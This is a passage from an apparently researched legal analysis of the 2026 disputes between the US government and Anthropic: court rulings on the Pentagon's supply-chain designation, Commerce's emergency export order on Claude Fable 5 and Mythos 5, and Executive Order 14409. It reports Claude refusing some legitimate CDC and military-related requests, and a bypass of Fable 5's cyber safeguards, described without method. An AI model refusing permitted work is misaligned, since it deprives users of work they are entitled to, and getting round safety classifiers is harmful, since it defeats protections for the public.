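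The wording of the 2018 act helped the Pentagon more. An American company with no foreign ties is plainly "any person", so the dispute was over what counts as manipulating a product. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires bad intent. The two judges therefore asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", and concluded that a supplier can be a risk if it openly prevents its product from doing something the Pentagon wants.

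Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the 2018 act to stop "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable would be a certain danger, not just a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, expects the decision to worry other vendors for the same reason.

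The wording offers some support for both readings. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But sabotage, hidden functions and data theft are all done without the owner's knowledge, and "otherwise manipulate" most naturally means other covert acts. Henderson's reading also gives the law a clearer limit. Nearly all commercial software comes with licence conditions and built-in restrictions, so under the majority's reading the Pentagon could treat almost any supplier as a risk. Suppliers would still be protected by the rule that exclusion must be necessary and that no milder measure is available, but the Pentagon makes that judgement itself, and the courts defer to it heavily.

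### The same events in two courtrooms

Although the courts considered many of the same events, Lin asked whether Anthropic might secretly sabotage its software, while Katsas and Rao needed to know only whether Claude might fail to do what the military asked.

The D.C. Circuit relied on the fact that Anthropic trains limits into Claude that had sometimes blocked government users. In California, the incident the Pentagon's lawyers cited most involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix. Katsas and Rao thought the motive did not matter, because the task goes undone even if the refusal is innocent.

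The two courts also read a second incident differently. During an overseas military operation, a disagreement arose over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in it. The D.C. Circuit thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The evidence in California was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised a question with a Pentagon software vendor. The record did not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morality. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and before the Pentagon imposed any of the measures, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

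Lin also examined how the Pentagon had reached its conclusion. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote this one. He explained that his office had taken over AI risk assessments in a reorganisation, but nobody had changed the rule. The rule is sensible because an official in the middle of a difficult negotiation is badly placed to judge whether the other side is dangerous. Hegseth then sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the discussion of milder measures that the law requires.

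The Pentagon had also begun auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, and it never told Lin that it had found any. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it and decides when to install it. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts.

The judges also disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon's predictions. The government argued in its Washington brief, quoted by Law & Crime, that deference was "at its apex" for such assessments. Katsas and Rao largely agreed. Lin accepted that she owed the Pentagon deference, but she found no articulable reason to suspect sabotage, so she had nothing to defer to.

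The rulings are easier to reconcile on the facts than they first appear, because Claude might refuse an order even if Anthropic would never sabotage it. The risk of a refusal would have been reason enough to buy something else.

### Notice

The courts disagree on one constitutional question. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon treated Anthropic fairly because it promptly explained the exclusion and then let the company contest it. Lin held that Anthropic should have had the chance to contest the exclusion before it was imposed.

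The dates suggest that the process was slower than "promptly" implies. Anthropic (2026) stated in its opening brief that it received notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued. The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that the company had received the Pentagon's decision on its request for reconsideration by 4 June, three months after the exclusion took effect.

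The 2018 act allows later notice in urgent cases, but urgency is hard to see here because the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to stop using Claude. The Pentagon could reply that halting new purchases was urgent even though safely removing existing software would take time. That reply would be fair if officials had learned of a new danger at the end of February, but they had learned instead that Anthropic would not sign.

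Lin relied partly on a decision about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, that the D.C. Circuit itself had issued nine days before hers. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of Chinese military companies. The court held that the government must notify a company, disclose the unclassified evidence and allow a written reply before applying such a label, unless it shows a particular need for speed. Hesai won less than Anthropic did in California, because the court left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected the procedure. But it would be odd if a company accused of working with the Chinese military were entitled to more notice than an American company with a Top Secret clearance.

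### Refusing a term or criticising the government

The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. According to the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term that the department considered essential, not for supporting more AI regulation. In California, government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have treated a company that refused silently the same way, and that it would hardly have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech.

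The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both arguments. The two restrictions had been in Anthropic's terms for about two years, and no one had treated them as a danger. Private negotiations had stayed polite, and officials mentioned a supply-chain risk only after the disagreement became public. Judge Lin thought the government had tried to make a deal in private while making an example of the company in public.

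Lin stressed that the measures came one day after Amodei's public refusal, but that day was also the deadline Hegseth had set on 24 February, so the timing fits either explanation. Michael's memo is better evidence because it gives the Pentagon's reasons in its own words. Michael wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose again when the company asked for an "approval role" in operations. He complained only after this that Anthropic was using the negotiations for publicity and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Because the contract terms come first, Lin's view that speech was the main reason is debatable. But she did not need speech to be the main reason, because once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without it.

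The government's own lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model "regardless of" its contractual rights. In that case, Anthropic could not have removed the danger by signing on 27 February, and its refusal to sign cannot fully explain the measures. The government might answer that the refusal showed how strongly the company held its views, and so how likely it was to act on them, but that would make those views part of the reason for the measures.

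The breadth of the February orders is further evidence that the government wanted to punish. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld covers the Pentagon's own contracts and subcontracts for its work, which is roughly what any customer could control. Without the insults and the official finding of danger, it would be an ordinary refusal to buy. Trump's order and the ban on contractors went much further, and the D.C. Circuit's judgment did not uphold them.

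Anthropic lost one claim in California. Citing the steel seizure case, it argued that the president had no power to tell every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had cited procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his authority. Her decision against the order therefore rests on retaliation and the lack of a hearing. A president who gave a similar order for honest reasons, after proper notice, might well win in court.

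### Who decides how the military uses a model

Much of the Pentagon's case is persuasive even without any suggestion of sabotage. Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A vendor that can withhold or alter an important technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm.

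As an example, Michael said in a sworn statement that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic probably meant this as flexibility, since the alternative was a flat ban. But an officer facing incoming missiles would have to ask a company in San Francisco for permission, and no armed force should accept that. Anthropic's managers are also unelected, and their successors might set different restrictions.

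All of this supports buying a different product. A company that declines to sell its model for a certain use has no veto over the operation, because the military can use another model, or people. Hegseth himself said there were plenty of willing vendors, and OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. The Pentagon had also adopted Claude while both restrictions were in force, so it had accepted whatever dependence this created. Officials could have negotiated a guarantee of continued service or kept a second supplier ready. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

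A supplier's refusal becomes more like a veto when its product is irreplaceable. The Defense Production Act would suit that situation better than a supply-chain designation, because the government would have to acknowledge that it needs the company. Even if courts let officials use the Act to rewrite a supplier's terms, the Act would be a strange way to obtain autonomous weapons, since the supplier objected that its product did not work well enough.

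The main argument against punishing a developer for speaking out is that it deters others from doing so. Developers know more than anyone about how their models fail, and a military buyer should want to hear it. If a company can lose customers for warning the Pentagon in public that a model is unfit for some purpose, the next developer may keep the warning to itself. A group of 38 people working in AI told Lin that the measures discouraged this kind of professional debate. Contractors' trade associations said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

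At the final hearing in California, someone asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no. This should worry people who agree with the Pentagon about Claude, because a later administration could use the same power against companies they like. Anthropic's supporters in Washington included retired military officers, former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, in the conservative magazine National Review, even called the designation "plain old bullying".

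### When a supplier's words are a security reason

By the end of the California case, the government no longer claimed that Claude carried a technical risk of its own. It argued instead that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon could not trust the company, and much of the evidence for this consisted of the company's statements.

The Pentagon should not have to ignore a supplier's stated intentions, which can be excellent evidence of danger. If an executive told a general that the company would disable its software during a war it disapproved of, the general should remove the software that day, and nobody could fairly call that censorship. Officials who grant security clearances also consider what applicants have said and written.

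Anthropic stated different intentions. In his announcement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and that the company had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". He had said openly which uses he would not sell for and had offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor. Someone planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet. The company's critical essays and interviews show that it disagreed with the government about AI, which is poor evidence that it would betray a customer.

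The government later cited a harsher message that Amodei sent his staff on 27 February, in which he called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about them "straight up lies". A news site published the message on 4 March, the day after the designation, so it cannot have been a reason for the designation. Had officials seen it earlier, it would have shown them that Amodei was angry, as many suppliers are when they lose a customer.

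A better argument for distrust concerns how Anthropic makes its models. The company trains Claude on a written constitution, a set of principles such as respecting privacy and balancing helpfulness against harm. The D.C. Circuit noted that Amodei describes this as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A model trained this way might refuse an order in an untested situation without anyone at Anthropic intending it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, and that Katsas worried the model was "still unpredictable".

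The most serious security concern in the dispute is that Claude might refuse military tasks. Other developers' models are black boxes too, but the government could reasonably worry more about a developer that deliberately trains its models to weigh ethical principles. The way to address this concern is to test Claude on realistic military tasks and reject it if it refuses too many. Amodei's interviews would add almost nothing to the test results, and a company that said nothing in public could sell a model with the same fault.

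A vendor's statements can therefore justify distrust on security grounds when they make a particular harm more likely, given the vendor's capabilities and past behavior. Officials should be able to name the harm and explain how the statements bear on it. If they can say only that the vendor has been a hostile or arrogant critic, they may still prefer to work with someone more agreeable, but they have no basis for telling others that the company is dangerous.

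### Where the cases stand

The two judgments leave the measures in different positions:

| Measure | Reach | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Every federal agency | Unlawful to carry out, according to the California court |
| Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic | All military contractors, including their private business | Set aside in California, after the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
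| Section 3252 designation | National security systems | Set aside in California |
| Section 4713 exclusion | The Pentagon's information technology and its contractors' work on it | Upheld in Washington |

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while its contractors may use Claude elsewhere. Lin's judgment does not require any agency to buy from Anthropic, and agencies can still end contracts lawfully. The government had earlier appealed her preliminary order of 26 March to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

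On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim in the petition that the ruling gives Hegseth and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's judgment.

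Full appeals courts rarely rehear cases, but this request has a better chance than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counted three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favouring the executive. Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably rehear this one too, though it had not announced a decision by then. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would need evidence of deception or subversion to use the 2018 act against a supplier. If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon could exclude another developer simply for enforcing limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

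## Stopping a model by emergency order

The supply-chain laws govern what the government and its contractors use, so they gave the Pentagon no power over Anthropic's other customers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law instead, and by midnight two of the company's models were offline everywhere. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) remarked that Commerce now considered Anthropic's models too dangerous for foreigners, after the Pentagon had blacklisted the company as too dangerous for government use.

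An emergency restriction is an order that immediately stops or limits the use of a model, before the developer gets the usual hearing. Such an order is legitimate if officials can name a specific danger and a law that lets them act on it, keep the order as narrow as the danger allows, and say when or on what condition it will end. An official can fit all of this into a one-page letter, so urgency is a poor reason to leave any of it out.

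### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, with smaller AI systems called classifiers checking each exchange and blocking anything that looked like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

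A source close to Anthropic told Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had notified officials of the launch several times in advance and that nobody objected. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company also told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

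On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, later wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or pull the model, and that Amodei had declined. A source familiar with Anthropic's side told Fortune (2026) that the company had no earlier sign that the government saw Fable as a threat, and that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

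Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter, noted that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

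The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Lutnick had not told the company to cut off Americans. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, and the talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed blocked, even though it has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, because officials could vet a list of organisations but not the public. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

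On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks ordinary programming work more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining within days that the model had gotten worse.

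Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, and assign staff to help test both.
- It would tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
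- It would work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating bypasses, something officials lacked in June. The draft scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it.

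Anthropic described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, but it was negotiating from a weak position. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases. A gift of computing power would be hard to defend as a condition for lifting the order because, unlike early notice of bypasses, it has no obvious connection with the danger that officials cited. Neither side has said whether the gift was a condition.

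### The law behind the letter

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department normally publishes a list of controlled items. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters are useful because they let officials act quickly, before a shipment leaves.

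Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this second provision before.

A ban that covers foreigners inside the United States also depends on the doctrine of "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. US permanent residents do not count as foreign. The rule makes sense for an engineer who could memorise a design and take it home, but it would burden many ordinary businesses if applied to an AI service. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company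 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that an American company might need to control access if its foreign employees used software that automatically sent their requests to Fable 5.

Commerce seems to have combined the speed of the military-intelligence rule with the breadth of the emerging-technology provision. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's order covered the whole world. The emerging-technology provision comes with an interagency and public notice process. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed that process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, testified in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

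### Is using a model an export?

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguished three things Commerce might be trying to control. The law fits some of them much better than others.

| Object of control | Foreigners affected | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Employees who work with them, and anyone who receives a copy | Good, because the weights are a transferable piece of technology |
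| Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code | Users who receive those outputs | Arguable, if the output is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every user | Doubtful, because users never receive the technology itself |

Lutnick's order covered all use, including remote use, in which a person sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Commerce had for years treated similar services as outside its authority. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which found that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. All three were still on the department's website in June. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, which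 suggests that House members thought the department lacked it.

The government's best reply is that distillation blurs the difference between using a model and obtaining it. Someone distills a model by sending it an enormous number of questions and training a new model on the answers. With enough answers, the new model may reproduce much of what the original does. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's reply weak. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rule on deemed exports excludes finished programs. Commerce also stated in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as receiving it.

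Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. His argument about outputs could support a narrower order against releasing attack code to foreigners, but it gives little support to an order that also stopped them from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as checking punctuation. The directive therefore probably lacked legal authority as applied to ordinary users, although it had a much firmer basis for foreigners with access to the weights.

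No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after the government lifted the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### The danger, and what rival models could do

The government had good reason to worry about the underlying model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities through Fable 5. Sacks claimed that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable, and Mayer Brown accepted that the public record gave Commerce a factual basis to fear foreign intelligence services. Kessler denied that a phone call had caused the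 order. In testimony reported by S&P Global (2026), he said that the order resulted from the government's own evaluation of the risks and that CAISI, another part of his department, did this kind of assessment.

Anthropic answered that the bypass had not reached the dangerous abilities. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find them. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same, so Chinese intelligence would have little need of Fable 5 for tasks that Kimi could do.

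Anthropic ran these tests itself and had much to gain from the result, but the government has published nothing that contradicts them. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers also tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the office whose expertise Kessler cited thought well of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate.

The tests measure only what Amazon's researchers obtained. A more determined attacker might have developed the same idea into something worse, and officials could not easily rule that out on a Friday afternoon, three days after the launch.

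Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two standards officials might have been applying: restricting a model only if it lets an adversary do something new, or restricting any model with a dangerous ability, even if competitors' models have it too. Hoefer takes the second standard seriously because waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

That argument is strong for weights that anyone can download, but weaker for a hosted model like Fable 5, which Anthropic could monitor for misuse and switch off at any time. Anthropic had also begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate bypasses, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). However, it could not undo an attack that had already happened or a rival's copying of the model's answers. The evidence was therefore enough to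 justify a pause of a few days while CAISI checked Amazon's report, but the public record contains much less to justify an order without an end date.

### Was security the real reason?

The government's conduct in June fits a security motive fairly well. Officials asked for a voluntary fix before issuing the order. Sacks said they issued it "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the problem, which is roughly what happened. The warning came from Amazon, which invests heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it is hard to see the complaint as an attempt to ruin the company.

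Other remarks sound more like a grudge. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. An administration official told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had made the wrong choice at every opportunity, and that people who had wanted to give it another chance were now reconsidering. Officials also complained that the company had failed to honour Executive Order 14409. That order created a voluntary process, which Anthropic could not have defied because it did not exist yet. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the classified testing under the order could not have started by 12 June.

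Kessler told Congress in July that developers now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the path set out in the executive order. This suggests that the June order became useful for winning cooperation, whatever its original purpose. The order may have been a pretext, but the public record does not prove it, and the case for pretext is considerably weaker than in the Pentagon dispute.

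### The scope of the order and the cost to defenders

The order was badly matched to the danger because it was based on nationality, and American and foreign criminals can exploit a flaw in the safeguards equally well. If Anthropic had been able to tell them apart, the order would have left the Americans free to exploit it. The shutdown protected against both groups only because the company could not comply more narrowly.

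Including Mythos 5 in the order is even harder to explain. Its approved partners already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block, so a way past those safeguards gave them nothing new. A separate leak would be a better reason, and some reports suggested that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. But Hoefer notes that this account came from a single source and that, according to Anthropic, the government never raised it.

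Commerce had less restrictive options, and it used two of them two weeks later when it exempted approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring those employees could have kept the company's own experts from fixing the problem. The government can fairly reply that it had tried the mildest option, a request, and that Amodei had refused. But Lutnick could have chosen something between a request and a worldwide ban, such as an order pausing only Fable 5, with a set date for review.

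Security professionals complained loudest about the order's effects. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 of them, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and a former AI officer at the NSA, signed an open letter telling the administration that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief and the letter's organiser, told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the order had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

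The order harmed defenders even if Anthropic was right that other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. The defenders who lost most were the Glasswing partners, who had been using Mythos 5's full abilities to find flaws before attackers did. Approved American organisations lost those abilities for two weeks, and other partners waited longer. Fable 5 had always blocked most security work, so its loss mattered less to defenders than to everyone else. Nobody has published a count of the repairs delayed or the attacks that succeeded as a result, but the older models that stayed online probably reduced the harm.

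Allied governments and foreign companies complained instead that they had lost access to both models overnight despite doing nothing wrong. RUSI expects this loss to strengthen the case for Europe to build its own models.

The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a port where inspectors can check serial numbers. The events of June showed that the company running a hosted model is also a very effective chokepoint. Anthropic could cut off access for everyone, but it could not separate foreign users from Americans. Until developers can do that reliably, any order limited to foreigners is likely to become a general shutdown, and officials should consider the harm to Americans before they issue one.

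### Why only Anthropic

The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Whether this was unfair depends on which danger worried officials. If they feared everything the underlying model could do, Anthropic was a special case, because its models were the best at exploiting flaws and someone had just reported a way to bypass the safeguards. If they feared what the bypass had produced, GPT-5.5 and several other models posed the same risk without a bypass.

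Lutnick's letter did not settle which it was. The members of Congress asked him whether the ability was unique to one developer and whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard. They also asked to see the results of any such tests. Officials later asked OpenAI to limit its new models, which suggests that they were becoming more consistent. The request also shows that they could obtain a restricted release without an export order.

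### Reasons given in private

Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no facts to support it. Anthropic said that by the evening of 12 June it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass. Officials had a reasonable motive for keeping the technical details out of the letter, because a public description could have helped attackers. That concern did not apply to sharing the details with Anthropic, which needed them to repair the safeguards. Anthropic was able to argue its case in almost daily meetings with officials after the shutdown, but the damage had already been done and no independent judge was involved.

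Commerce could have explained the general standard without describing the bypass. Mayer Brown suggested that the department identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control on any model that has them, using a temporary category that already exists in the export rules. Developers would then know in advance what might trigger a restriction. Kessler told the July hearing that he expected more rules on model releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Lutnick had written on 26 June that he could readjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, but did not specify which circumstances.

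## When voluntary review works like a licence

Two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI held back the general release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. OpenAI received no public order. It may have agreed because it shared the officials' worries, wanted their goodwill, or had seen what happened to the last developer that refused.

A company can refuse an official's plain request without penalty, so the official needs no special legal power to make it. When the request is backed by a threat, refusing can bring a penalty such as an investigation, a lost contract or an export order, though the official may never mention it. A legal requirement also carries a penalty for refusal, but it must be written down under a power the legislature granted, and the company can ask a court whether that power exists. De facto licensing develops when pressure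 replaces law, and developers in practice need the government's approval to release a model even though no law requires it.

### How courts tell a request from a threat

The leading American case is about paperbacks. Rhode Island's Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for readers under 18. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but it reminded distributors in its notices that it could recommend prosecutions and that the police had copies of the lists. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done about the listed books. One distributor, Max Silverstein, stopped filling orders for them and returned his unsold copies to the publishers.

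In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), Rhode Island argued that its commission's notices to book distributors were only advice. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the publishers, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. It also objected that the commission gave publishers no hearing and that no court reviewed its lists. It did not forbid officials to consult a distributor privately if they were honestly trying to help it obey the law.

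*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned an official with much stronger powers, Maria Vullo, who regulated banks and insurers in New York. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's in 2018 that she would go easier on unrelated breaches of insurance law if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion. It considered how much power Vullo had over the insurers, how she had worded her message, whether she had mentioned bad consequences, and whether the insurers had understood it as a threat. Some of the insurance sold to NRA members was illegal, but that did not excuse the alleged coercion. The NRA still had to prove its allegations, and an appeals court later found Vullo immune from paying damages.

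Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users, but none of the platforms, had sued the Biden administration, accusing it of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held, by six votes to three, that they had no standing because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals or would probably cause more. It did not decide whether the officials had gone beyond persuasion.

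Murthy is a serious obstacle to a lawsuit by anyone outside the arrangement between a developer and the government. A business that could not get GPT-5.6 in June would have to show that the government was responsible and that the same thing was likely to happen again. OpenAI's public statements would make the first point fairly easy to show, but the second would be harder. OpenAI would have a much simpler case, but a company that complies to stay on good terms with officials is unlikely to sue them.

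All three cases are about speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech, so a developer might have to argue instead that an agency exceeded its statutory powers. The questions the Court asked in Vullo are still a good way to judge pressure on a company, whatever it sells.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The White House order of 2 June 2026 deals mostly with protecting government networks and repairing software flaws. Section 3 covers the review of new models.

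Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see the assessment of its own model.

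The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must first consult several other officials. The phrase follows a clause about setting the threshold, so it could refer to the threshold, to the decision about each model, or to both. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as both, which would let one person write the standard and apply it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this person runs an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. The NSA is a natural choice for judging hacking tools but has much less practice explaining its decisions to the public.

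Under the voluntary framework described in Section 3(b), a developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and "collaborate" with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, officials had planned on 90 days, and the cut was critical to winning over the industry.

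The clause counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, though many people took them to mean a delay before public release. It puts no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. As Just Security notes, the government and a developer might never release a model more widely. Section 3 lets officials look at the model, but it doesn't specify what they may do if they find something alarming, and nothing in it empowers them to stop the model's release.

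Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's conduct a stark contradiction of the disclaimer.

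The disclaimer in Section 3(c) covers only "this section", and Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws, including export-control law. Trump therefore did not break a promise in the text, although a developer that had read Section 3(c) as a general assurance would have felt misled. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer cannot sue officials for ignoring the disclaimer.

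### GPT-5.6

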